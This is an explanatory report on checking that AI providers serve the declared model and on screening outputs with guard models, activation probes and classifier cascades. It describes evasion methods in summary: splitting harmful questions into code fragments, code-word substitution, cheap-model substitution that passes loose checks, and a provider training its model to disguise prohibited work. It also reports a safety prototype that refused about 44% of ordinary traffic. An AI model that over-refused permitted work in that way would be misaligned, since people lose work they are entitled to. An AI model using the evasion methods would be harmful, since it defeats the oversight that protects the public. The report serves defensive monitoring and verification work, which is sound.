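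By default, Song's system accepts a response even if just under half of the computational work behind it is wrong. Typical cheats, such as serving a smaller model, affect nearly all of that work and would fail. Lowering the limit to 10% requires 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

The default also lets just under half of the tokens break the sampling rule. That looks too loose, because at least 76% of tokens matched in the Token-DiFR tests even when the provider used the wrong seed. A provider could probably generate the answer with a small model, run the real model over it once in prefill, and stay within both limits.

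The 450-second result is for a very small model and a lighter setting with 153 samples. Song has only partly tested larger models and has not yet proved that the newest version of the system hides the weights. These are one author's results in a preprint, so they are better evidence that the approach is plausible than that it is ready.

### What a proof costs

Anthropic measured FlashProve and found that it takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as processing the same text in prefill. If a prefill recheck takes 40% as much computing as the original request, as in the earlier example, a proof takes roughly 30 to 40 times as much as the original request.

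Solberg puts the price of a 4,096-token Sable proof at 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens. The earlier estimate for rechecking Llama 3 70B in prefill was $0.22 per million, for a model twice the size.

Proving every answer of a busy service would take too much compute, but a verifier could ask for proofs of only a random sample. At FlashProve's speed, proving 3,000 answers of 1,024 tokens each would take a single H100 about eight hours. The provider would have to commit to all its answers before the verifier draws the sample, and serve the whole-number model to everyone, since any answer might be chosen. For spot checks, converting the model to whole numbers and the short context are bigger obstacles than the compute needed for proving.

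### Opening random parts of the computation

In the protocol from Anchuri and colleagues, the verifier opens committed activations along a few random paths and checks that each opened value follows from the values and weights that feed into it. The protocol is much faster than a full proof.

For Llama 2 7B, committing took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM, and verification took 12.4 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds. The proof is larger, at about 3.4 MB, because the provider has to reveal the weights along each path. Repeated checks would therefore reveal more of a closed model.

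The verifier has to trust the statistical assumption that models which behave differently also have clearly different activations. Any single check could miss a small change to a few values, so the method works best with repeated audits and penalties. In another version, two competing servers run the same request, and if their results differ, the verifier narrows the dispute to a single step. This works only if at least one server is honest.

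### Hiding test tokens in an encrypted prompt

Some customers already pay for private inference, in which the provider computes on a prompt it can't read. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that relies on this secrecy. The customer inserts three test tokens at random places in the prompt and blocks the model from mixing them with the real text. The provider returns logits for every position, and the customer compares the test tokens' logits with stored values from the genuine model.

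In honest runs on small Llama and Qwen models, numerical noise shifted the test logits by at most 10.9 in total. A single step of fine-tuning, the smallest dishonest change, shifted them by at least 471. With 100 real tokens, a provider that guesses where the test tokens are has about a 1 in 177,000 chance of being right.

A provider has a better chance of cheating undetected if it skips part of the work. If it leaves out one random token of the 103, it avoids all three test tokens 97% of the time, but it saves very little computation. If it leaves out half, it still goes undetected about 12% of the time.

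Pal and colleagues estimate that the fastest version of their method is about 15 times faster than a zero-knowledge proof for one forward pass of Llama 2 7B. It is still far slower than ordinary inference, so it makes sense mainly for customers who need the privacy anyway. They have to trust the encryption and whoever computed the stored values. The method also requires public weights, which rules out most closed models.

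### Replaying a few layers in an enclave

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, can rerun a closed model without showing the weights to the customer. Most enclaves are too small for a large model, so *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) splits the model into blocks of layers. The provider runs the model normally, stores the values passed between blocks, and sends the customer hashes of these values. Later the customer picks some blocks at random, and an enclave on the provider's premises recomputes only those. The enclave then tells the customer whether the results match the stored values within a rounding tolerance.

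This method works with ordinary floating-point arithmetic and needs no computationally intensive proof, but the customer has to trust the enclave's manufacturer, including its secret keys and its defences against physical attacks. The method also relies on the hash the provider published for the base model. Rival states that distrust each other's chips are unlikely to agree to use it.

### Choosing a method

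The choice depends mainly on who can run the weights and what the provider will agree to:

1. **The verifier has the weights and logged seeds.** Recompute a random sample in prefill. This is the normal case for a laboratory, and for an inspector if the rules provide secured hardware.
2. **The weights are public, but the host gives no seeds.** Rent a GPU, request some answers at temperature zero and score them with Token-DiFR. Add *API-TAIL* or the rank-based test on ordinary requests, in case the host treats temperature zero specially. A few hundred requests should catch large substitutions, but probably not 8-bit weights.
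3. **The weights are public, but the customer can't run them.** Ask the host for a proof like Sable's on the few answers that justify several cents each, or rely on someone else's audit.
4. **A reseller offers a closed model.** Compare its answers with those from the developer's own service, as *KBF* does.
5. **The developer itself serves the closed model.** Save answers and test for changes over time. Evidence about a particular answer needs the developer's cooperation. Enclave replay is the more practical request for a large model if the customer trusts the chip maker. Otherwise the customer needs a zero-knowledge proof, which for now means short texts and a converted model.

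## Screening outputs for compliance with lightweight classifiers

An answer can pass every check described so far and still break a rule, so its content also has to be checked. People can't read billions of answers a day, so providers use classifiers, which are programs that score each text by how likely it is to break a particular rule.

### From a written rule to a working classifier

Building a classifier takes six steps:

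1. Write the rule down as lists of prohibited and permitted content.
2. Collect or generate examples of both, and label them.
3. Decide whether the classifier will read the answer alone or together with its prompt.
4. Train the classifier on the labelled examples.
5. Run it on permitted traffic and set a threshold that few of those texts exceed.
6. Decide what happens to a text that scores above the threshold.

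*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) calls the lists in step 1 a constitution. Its example, on chemical weapons, prohibits help with acquiring, producing or delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals. The permitted list includes high-school chemistry, the properties of household products, and harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID. Those requests may break other rules, but this classifier is supposed to ignore them.

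For step 2, they had a language model without safety training write questions and answers for each category, so each example's label came from its category. They then translated and paraphrased the examples and wrapped some of them in known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) also started from generated text but had people label it, because a model asked for a prohibited example doesn't always produce one. The team selected 15,000 of about 134,000 texts for labelling, mostly ones for which an existing model's predictions were uncertain. Three raters judged each text, and the majority vote set its label. The team used 10,500 of the labelled texts for training and 4,500 for testing.

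Step 3 matters because an answer can look harmless on its own. For example, attackers have told a model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". The answer then looks like a recipe to a classifier unless it also reads the prompt, which explains the substitution.

The threshold in step 5 determines which mistakes the provider accepts. If a provider scores 10,000 permitted conversations and puts the threshold just below the tenth-highest score, the false positive rate is 0.1%. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose thresholds for a classifier of cyberattack requests by minimising a weighted average of its errors. A false alarm on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a legitimate security question 2. They gave false alarms on ordinary traffic the highest weight because real attacks are very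 rare.

In step 6, the provider can block the text, pass it to a better classifier or save it for human review. To block a streamed answer, the provider must score it while the model is still writing, because users see the text as it arrives. Sharma and colleagues tested this on about 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts. In 1.17% of cases, the text released before the classifier stopped the answer was already harmful. A verifier who checks records afterwards can score the whole text at once.

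### Guard models

A guard model is a language model that reads a text and labels it. ShieldGemma comes in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Its prompt contains the user's message, the answer if there is one, and a rule, followed by a question about whether the text violates the rule. The reply has to begin with "Yes" or "No", so the software needs only the probabilities of those two tokens, which it combines into a single score:

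$$p = \frac{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + \alpha}{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + e^{LL(\text{No})/T} + 2\alpha}$$

$LL$ is the logarithm of the probability the guard model gives the token. $T$ is a temperature and $\alpha$ is a constant, and raising either moves the score closer to 50%. Suppose the guard model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6, "No" 0.2, and other tokens the remaining 0.2. With $T$ = 1 and $\alpha$ = 0, the settings in the published tests, the score is 0.6/0.8, or 75%. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.1 lowers the score to 70%.

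Each run of the guard covers one rule, so to screen an answer for hate speech, harassment, dangerous content and sexual content, the provider runs it four times and takes the highest score.

On ShieldGemma's own test of model answers, classifier size made little difference. The 2-billion-parameter version had an F1 score of 0.743 and the 27-billion-parameter version 0.758. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that were right. GPT-4 scored 0.713, but ShieldGemma had an advantage because the test examples came from the same pipeline as its training data. Size seems to matter more against deliberate attacks. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes, and the larger ones consistently caught more jailbreaks at the same false positive rate.

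A guard model needs only the text, so it works with any served model. A customer can run one on answers from GPT or Claude. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) adds that a separate guard can reject a prompt before the served model starts processing it. The drawback is that a second language model has to read every token.

### Probes

A probe avoids that second reading by using the activations that the served model has already computed. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation at token $t$ by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

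$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations, $W$ is the list of weights and $b$ is the constant. A standard formula, $1/(1+e^{-z_t})$, turns the score $z_t$ into a probability. With three activations of 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, weights of 0.8, −0.6 and 0.4, and a constant of −1.5, the score is 0.9 and the probability is 71%.

A probe needs very little computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) consider one that reads every layer of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They count 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, so the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter guard model needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

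Training a probe for streamed text is harder than it looks from the formula, because each label applies to a whole conversation. Suppose two users open conversations with the same question about the history of chemistry, and only one goes on to ask about nerve agents. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate of harm towards 50% throughout the shared opening, even though that opening is harmless.

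Cunningham and colleagues handle this by averaging the scores over the last 16 tokens, so that a single odd token can't trigger a flag, and then weighting each position by how strongly the averaged score $\bar{z}_t$ points to harm:

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau}}$$

With $\tau$ = 1, as in their experiments, three positions with scores of −4, −2 and 3 get weights of 0.1%, 0.7% and 99.2%. The harmless opening of a conversation labelled harmful therefore gets almost no weight. In a conversation labelled harmless, a confident false alarm at any position gets nearly all the weight, so training penalises it heavily.

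A probe on Claude Sonnet 4 was tested on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, at a threshold that flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did better than a small separate classifier and almost as well as one built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions than either classifier.

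In long texts, the probe's accuracy depends heavily on how it combines its token scores. Kramár and colleagues hid attack requests in prompts filled with code. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of them, because the harmless tokens diluted the signal. A more elaborate probe, which took the highest average over any ten tokens in a row, missed 3% and wrongly flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts. They studied only prompts, so these numbers may not carry over to answers.

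Several probes can share the same activations. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that scores the user's intent, the safety of the answer and the risk of invented facts while the model writes the answer. But a probe fits only the model it was trained on. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that most studies test a probe on the model version it was developed for, so they do not show whether it still works after an update.

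The served model can also screen its own outputs. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's software adds a short instruction after each of Claude's answers to give a safety assessment. The conversation is already in the key-value cache, so the extra computation is processing the instruction and generating a few output tokens. On Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. Those percentages measure agreement with the other classifier, which also makes mistakes. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that these flags only mark conversations for later review. Blocking 1% of harmless conversations would annoy a lot of users.

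### Cascades

A cascade runs a cheap classifier on everything and a costlier one on whatever looks suspicious. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, on the probe's score:

| Probe's score | Decision |
|---|---|
| $\tau_1$ or lower | Permitted |
| Between $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ | A language model decides |
| $\tau_2$ or higher | Prohibited |

If the first classifier takes $c_1$ of computing per text, the second takes $c_2$, and a share $e$ of texts goes on to the second, the average cost is

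$$c = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

When a probe screens first, $c_1$ is close to zero, so the cost depends almost entirely on $e$. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, a probe backed by Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The saving is fairly certain, but they warn that most of their error bars overlap, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain.

The table below shows how much compute the three tools would add to serving the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, which needs about 54 billion operations per token. In the cascade row, 5.5% of the traffic is assumed to go on to the guard model.

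| Tool | What it reads | Operations per token | Share of the served model's operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-billion-parameter guard, one rule | Text | 8 billion | 15% |
| Linear probe on all layers | Activations | 377,000 | 0.0007% |
| Probe, then guard | Activations for all traffic, text for some | 440 million | 0.8% |

### Anthropic's first system

The best-documented cascade grew out of a 2025 system without a cascade, in which Sharma and colleagues used one classifier to screen the prompt and another to screen the answer. They first tested a prototype that prioritised security above all else. About 183 active red-teamers, people paid to look for weaknesses, spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it. None of their reports contained even half-detailed answers to all ten test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. However, the prototype also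 refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which made it impractical as a product.

A second version used smaller classifiers, built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a longer list of permitted content. It blocked 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, while Claude's own training blocked 14%. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

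Sharma and colleagues estimated that the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of serving Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took 1,000 real exchanges, averaging 19,323 prompt tokens and 607 answer tokens, and applied Anthropic's public prices to the tokens each model would read or write. They did not measure the cost on servers. Prompts made up about 97% of the text the classifiers had to read.

Anthropic's post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that a bug bounty on the first-generation system found one universal jailbreak, a strategy that works across most questions in a field.

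### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of attack that got past separate classifiers for prompts and answers. Some attackers split a harmful question into pieces, such as functions scattered through a computer program, and had Claude reassemble it. Others used code words such as food flavorings. Both kinds of attack made Claude less capable. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. Because the drop varied so much, the researchers expect attackers to find methods that reduce Claude's capability less.

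They rebuilt the system in three stages.

The exchange classifier is a single classifier that reads the prompt and then, with the prompt still in context, reads the answer in batches as Claude writes it. It used 50% more compute than the previous generation's classifiers because a Haiku-sized model read the answers instead of a smaller one.

In the two-stage cascade, a first classifier, about a third the size of the second, screens everything and passes on about 10%. It can be allowed many false alarms because a flag only sends the material to the second classifier. This system needed 5.4 times less computing than the exchange classifier. The updated second-stage classifier already needed 3 times less when run alone, so the cascade accounts for a factor of about 1.8.

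**The production system.** A linear probe on Claude's activations replaces the first stage and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. A classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads those exchanges, and the final score combines both:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives a suspicious exchange a score of 2 and the classifier gives it −3, the combined score is −0.25, just on the classifier's side of zero. Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On the attack data, the probe's scores agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other.

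The reported savings are consistent with each other. In the two-stage cascade, each exchange takes on average 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the work of a full second-stage run. In the production system it takes about 0.055 times, or about one-eighth as much as in the cascade. Multiplying this 8-fold saving by the cascade's 5.4-fold saving over the exchange classifier gives about 43, close to the reported saving of roughly 40 times.

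| System | Computing, previous generation = 100% | Refusals on production traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-team attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Production system | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

### What the screening adds to the cost of serving Claude

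The 40-fold saving is relative to the exchange classifier, the most expensive set in the table. Relative to the previous generation, the saving is about 29-fold. Both figures compare sets of classifiers with each other, so neither shows how much screening adds to the provider's costs.

Anthropic estimates that the system would add roughly 1% extra computing if it ran on Claude Opus 4 traffic. A rough check gives a similar result. If the previous generation added 23.7% and the new system needs 3.5% as much, it adds about 0.8%. The 23.7% and 3.5% figures refer to somewhat different setups, because the previous generation in the table used a smaller answer classifier than the 2025 system and guarded a different Claude model.

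The 1% overhead also depends on which model is served. Screening an exchange takes about the same amount of compute whichever model wrote it, so the percentage overhead is larger for a model that uses less compute. The published traffic figures come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which presumably uses less compute than Opus 4, so its overhead is probably above 1%.

The percentage also depends on how much traffic reaches the second stage. Cunningham and colleagues report a 100-fold saving on the red-team data from putting a probe in front of the Haiku classifier. In production, 5.5% of traffic reached the second stage, which would make the saving about 18-fold.

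### Refusals and red-teaming

The production system flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, the classifiers score real traffic without affecting it. Anthropic describes the result as an 87% drop from the first system's 0.38%.

That comparison flatters the new system. The 0.38% was an increase in refusals on 5,000 conversations with an older model. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the previous generation on production traffic, it refused only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The production system also refuses slightly more than the exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade did. What it gains over them is mainly lower cost. (The paper counts all flagged queries, some of which may really have been prohibited.)

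Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which the paper defines as an attack that gets at least half-detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. Nobody found an attack that worked on all eight.

Cunningham and colleagues rank the systems by vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, and the production system comes first with 0.005, compared with 0.019 for the previous generation. The ranking is uncertain because so few vulnerabilities were found. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The campaigns also attacked different Claude models, and four of the eight questions were replaced partway through the series.

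A bounty programme can miss universal jailbreaks. The programme found none for the two-stage cascade, but experts working outside it did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

Anthropic has since extended the approach. Claude Fable 5 launched in 2026 with classifiers that Anthropic says detect and block dangerous uses in cybersecurity. In June a researcher claimed to have bypassed the model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs didn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only public information (SecurityWeek). The company also warned that users may see more false positives while it refines the classifiers (Fortune, 2026).

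### Using the recheck to run a probe

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) states that scoring a text with a probe takes no extra pass if the text has already gone through the monitored model and the software kept the activations. Otherwise it takes one pass.

When validators in the network that Jaghouar and colleagues describe recheck an answer in prefill, they already use the activations from that pass to check fingerprints. A verifier could also feed those activations to a probe, so that one run of the model would serve both the correctness check and the compliance check. This is an inference from two separate lines of work. Karvonen and colleagues designed the prefill pass to check correctness, and Cunningham and colleagues designed their probe for live traffic.

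A linear probe would add negligible arithmetic, at 377,000 operations per token on top of 54 billion in the Gemma example. The verifier also need not store every layer's activations, which would take about 750 megabytes for a 2,000-token record at 16 bits per value. Because a linear probe sums contributions from each layer, the verifier can calculate each contribution when the pass reaches that layer, then discard the activations. Similarly, Cunningham and colleagues found when training their probes that recomputing activations was faster than saving and reloading them.

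A laboratory would gain little from this for its live screening, because its servers have the activations while they generate the answer. The combination is more useful to an inspector who doesn't trust the provider's word that it screens its traffic. The check could work like this:

1. The provider commits to its probe, its second-stage classifier and its thresholds, and logs the scores and the decision for every answer.
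2. The verifier runs the usual correctness check on a random sample of records.
3. It runs the committed probe on the activations from the same pass and compares the score with the logged one.
4. If the score is above the threshold for a second look, it runs the second-stage classifier too and checks the final decision.

Rerunning the classifiers treats screening as part of the specification. It could expose a provider that switched them off to save money or please a customer, and it could also expose accidents. During the first red-teaming programme, a software error let users receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. A rerun would have shown that the answer continued after it should have stopped, provided the record held the text users actually received.

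Benign noise also affects the probe's score, because prefill and decode round differently. An answer that scores close to the threshold could fall on one side in the provider's run and the other in the verifier's. The verifier would have to measure how much scores vary between honest runs and allow for that, as it does with Token-DiFR.

The probe is less trustworthy when the tokens fail the correctness check, because another model may have written the answer. In that case, the activations in the verifier's pass never existed on the provider's server. The probe still scores how the specified model processes the text, but nobody can compare that score with the provider's log. A guard model avoids this problem because it reads only the text.

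Random rechecks can show whether the provider's screening works as declared, but the provider still has to screen every output, because a sample will rarely include the few dangerous ones.

### Whose classifier to run

With a committed copy of the provider's classifier, a verifier can check whether the provider applied its own screening. But the provider could train a lenient classifier and apply it faithfully, so the verifier needs its own classifier to test outputs against the rule as the verifier understands it.

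The easiest choice is a guard model, which the verifier can train without the provider's help and use on several providers. It has to read each sampled text again, but this is practical for a few thousand records. A probe built by the verifier would need less compute to run but would be harder to build, because the verifier would have to train it on activations from the declared model and probably retrain it after each update. An inspector would have to do this work inside the secured hardware. A new rule may also require new training examples. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* found that a signal learned from one kind of compliance task carried over to unfamiliar scenarios, but not to a different kind of task.

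A lightweight classifier is small enough to share easily. The probe in the Gemma example has about 188,000 weights and is under 400 kilobytes, compared with 8 gigabytes for a 4-billion-parameter guard at 16 bits. Secrecy is a bigger concern than size, because anyone with a copy of a classifier can try different wordings until one gets past it. The provider will therefore want its copy to stay inside the secured hardware, and the verifier has the same reason to hide its own classifier from the provider.

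A customer who can't rerun the model could instead ask for evidence from hardware. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), an enclave runs a publicly known guard around the provider's private AI agent. The enclave returns each response with a signed statement that identifies the guard program and contains a hash of the input and the response. *KNOX* (2026) signs a record of each model's weights, input and output, so that the provider can't secretly swap the model that acts as judge. Both methods require the customer to trust the hardware maker, and neither establishes that the guard's verdict was right.

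## What compliance screening misses and wrongly flags

A classifier with a very low false positive rate can still be wrong about nearly everything it flags. Suppose a provider handles 10 million exchanges a day and its classifiers flag 0.05% of them, or 5,000, which is the rate Anthropic measured for its production cascade. If ten exchanges break the rule and the classifiers catch nine, only 0.18% of the flags are correct.

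The general formula is

$$\text{share of flags that are real} = \frac{sb}{sb + f(1-b)}$$

where $b$ is the share of exchanges that break the rule (the base rate), $s$ is the share of those that the classifier catches, and $f$ is the false positive rate. In the example, $b$ is one in a million. For half the flags to be real, $f$ would have to fall to about 0.00009%, over 500 times lower. But if 1% of exchanges broke the rule, the same classifiers would be right about 95% of the time.

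Published tests usually contain a much higher share of violations than real traffic. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports results for an open multilingual guard model on 29,053 answers, 16.6% of them harmful. The model wrongly flagged 1,482 harmless answers and missed 360 harmful ones, so about three-quarters of its flags were right. At the same error rates, it would catch about nine of the ten violations in the example and raise about 600,000 false alarms.

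The provider can run a slower, more accurate classifier on the 5,000 flagged exchanges and have people read the ones it also flags. The table assumes that this classifier flags eight of the nine real violations and 1% of the false alarms, and that the reviewers make no mistakes.

| Stage | Exchanges | Real violations | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 10,000,000 | 10 | 0.0001% |
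| After the usual screening | 5,000 | 9 | 0.18% |
| After the slower classifier | 58 | 8 | 14% |
| After human review | 8 | 8 | 100% |

At five minutes per exchange, reading all 5,000 flags would take 417 hours a day, or about 52 full-time reviewers. Reading the slower classifier's 58 flags would take less than five hours. The slower classifier also reduces the number of innocent conversations that strangers read from 4,991 a day to 50, but it misses one more violation.

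These assumptions are optimistic. Anthropic's 0.05% is the rate after two classifiers, so the remaining false alarms are probably the harmless exchanges that look most like violations, and another classifier may flag them too. Reviewers also make mistakes, especially on technical subjects.

Human review is also too slow for a live conversation, so the provider has to either block all 5,000 exchanges immediately or let the nine dangerous answers through and deal with them later.

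A random sample of 3,000 exchanges would almost certainly contain none of the ten violations, but an inspector who opened 3,000 of the 5,000 flagged records would find about five. Sampling the flagged records only works if the provider's flags are genuine, and it can't find the violation that the classifiers missed.

### Which rules a text can test

Some rules depend on facts that aren't in the text, so even a perfect reader could not apply them to a single exchange.

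| What the rule prohibits | Example | Can a classifier of single exchanges test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Instructions for making a nerve agent | Yes |
| Purpose | Speeding up the training of a frontier model during a pause on AI research | Only if the text reveals the purpose |
| Aggregate use | Several accounts each obtain a harmless piece of a prohibited project | No |

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives a formal definition of the case that suits a classifier. A conversation contains direct harm if at least one message achieves a harmful aim by itself:

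$$\exists i \leq t, \quad \exists h \in \mathcal{H} : \quad c_i \models h$$

Here $c_i$ is the $i$-th of $t$ messages and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of harmful aims. The paper adds that nobody can know all of $\mathcal{H}$ in advance. Even a content rule will therefore miss dangers its writers didn't think of.

Rules about purpose are harder to screen for. *Article VIII*, a draft treaty clause from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would restrict improvements to the methods used to create frontier models if those improvements would make the models more capable or efficient. If an engineer asks a model to make some training code run faster, the answer might be the same, word for word, whether the code is for a hospital's image scanner or a frontier model.

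Biological weapons inspectors have a similar problem. According to the Georgetown Security Studies Review, activities that might concern them are often indistinguishable from legitimate research.

Instead of a rule about purpose, the parties could prohibit something visible, such as all help with code that trains language models. A classifier could test compliance with that rule much more easily, but the rule would also stop harmless student projects and miss research that involves no such code. Baker and colleagues make the general point that verifying compliance with a technical rule doesn't show that the rule achieves its policy aim.

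A breach can also depend on who receives the text. Just Security discusses export controls and how a user in a restricted country might try to get a model to produce controlled technical information. An inspector needs to know where the user is as well as what the model wrote.

The evidence of some misuse is spread over many exchanges. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives the example of someone using a model to get a remote job under a false identity. No single request may look suspicious, so the paper argues that providers have to look for misuse across separate conversations.

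Some evidence suggests that comparing activity across accounts helps catch attacks. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), attackers who split a task among accounts could take more than twice as many actions before standard monitors detected them. A monitor that compared accounts caught more of these attacks. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of them on different accounts.

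But the provider has to know which accounts belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) examines what happens when it doesn't, keeping the visible traffic the same and changing only whether a group of accounts belongs to one team or to unrelated users. A monitor that sees only the traffic cannot tell these cases apart.

Sampling individual exchanges at random is a poor way to find such projects. If a project consists of 20 exchanges among 10 million, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 1 in 58,000 chance of including at least two of them. An inspector would do better to pick accounts at random and read all their exchanges over a period, but this intrudes much more on those users' privacy.

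### How guard models perform on unfamiliar material

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open guard models on 1,445 prompts, of which 145 were new and the rest came from public collections. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but it classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly and only 33.8% of the new ones. The margin of error for the 145 new prompts is about eight points, far too small to explain the drop.

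Young suspects that the guards had seen some of the public prompts in training. The new prompts may also have been harder, because they were of different kinds and many presented harmful requests as professional work. One of IBM's guards, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, had a gap of only 6.5 points.

The LlamaGuard models in the same test accepted 97–99% of harmless prompts but caught only 4.5–21.8% of harmful ones. The low detection rate may partly reflect a difference between the test's criteria for rejecting a prompt and the guards' own. Of the 935 prompts that the guards were supposed to reject, 700 came from collections of jailbreaks, and a guard trained to recognise harmful topics might not flag a jailbreak's wording. The study is a preprint by a single author, and it tested prompts rather than answers.

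Classifiers that read activations also do worse on unfamiliar material. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained a simple classifier on Llama 3.1 8B's activations to recognise malicious prompts. Its AUC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, and 0.912 when they came from datasets left out of training. The chance that a random harmless prompt scores higher than a random malicious one therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. A provider that tests its classifier only on new examples from the training datasets won't notice this weakness.

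*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) found that guard models generalise poorly to types of failure absent from their training, although larger guards did better. According to the paper, however, commercial guards are trained on many more types of failure than its own guards were.

**Other languages.** *HaloGuard 2.0* tested its guard on 1,709 conversations, each in 17 languages. The guard missed 4.6% of harmful answers in English and 22.2% in Hindi. This is the developers' own test, and they generated some training data from failures on the same benchmark, so the guard may do worse on new text.

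Guards can also be too strict in other languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes how a guard can learn to treat a non-Latin script as a sign of danger, which raises the scores of harmless text in that script. An inspector therefore needs separate error rates for each language. With a single threshold for every language, a provider could do prohibited work in the one where the guard misses the most violations.

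*Exstill* (2026) compared guards on 72,229 items from 21 public benchmarks in six languages. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and two Qwen3Guard models flagged 17.8–29.2% of harmless content, while the developers' own 4-billion-parameter guard flagged 9.8%. The developers were testing their guard against competitors, so the comparison may favor it. Benchmarks often include harmless questions that sound dangerous, so the rates on ordinary traffic are probably much lower.

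**Long agent transcripts.** An AI agent works through a task in many steps, such as opening files and running programs. *PASTABench* (2026) points out that existing guards typically judge each step separately, which makes it hard to notice a danger that builds up over steps that are harmless on their own.

In *BraveGuard* (2026), off-the-shelf guards averaged 38.79% accuracy on long records of agents using computers, while guards the researchers trained on such records averaged 82.38%. These researchers, too, were testing their own method, but the result suggests that a guard built for chat needs retraining before anyone relies on it for agents.

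*The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on transcripts of 2 to 64 turns. When the monitors had the information they needed, including the rule and a second transcript for comparison, five did as well or better on longer transcripts. The other two were nearly perfect on short transcripts but lost up to 39 points on longer ones, where they were barely better than chance. Monitors given only one transcript scored about 50% at every length, because the test was designed so that a single transcript contained no evidence either way.

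A deployed classifier may not stop a skilled attacker with plenty of time. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites work by Davies and colleagues (2026) on jailbreaks that get past external classifiers. Few independent error rates are available for the classifiers companies deploy, and most of the public evidence comes from the companies' own tests, such as Anthropic's red-teaming.

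### When the provider is the suspect

A company that screens its users can keep its classifier secret and close the accounts of people who probe it. Screening is much harder for an inspector who suspects the company itself, because the company trains the model and can also write the prompts. If the company also has the inspector's classifier, it can test outputs in private and train its model to produce prohibited work that the classifier passes.

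Error rates measured on ordinary users are a poor guide to how well a classifier screens a provider that has its own copy of it. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of the ways to word a prohibited answer. The provider can test wordings privately and needs about ten tries on average to find one that passes, whereas a user risks a ban with each attempt.

The correctness check and limits on retries make it harder for the provider to rewrite answers or regenerate them until one passes. But if the provider has trained the declared model to disguise prohibited work, the outputs will still match the recomputation. The inspector would have to discover the disguise by testing the model or working out what its outputs mean.

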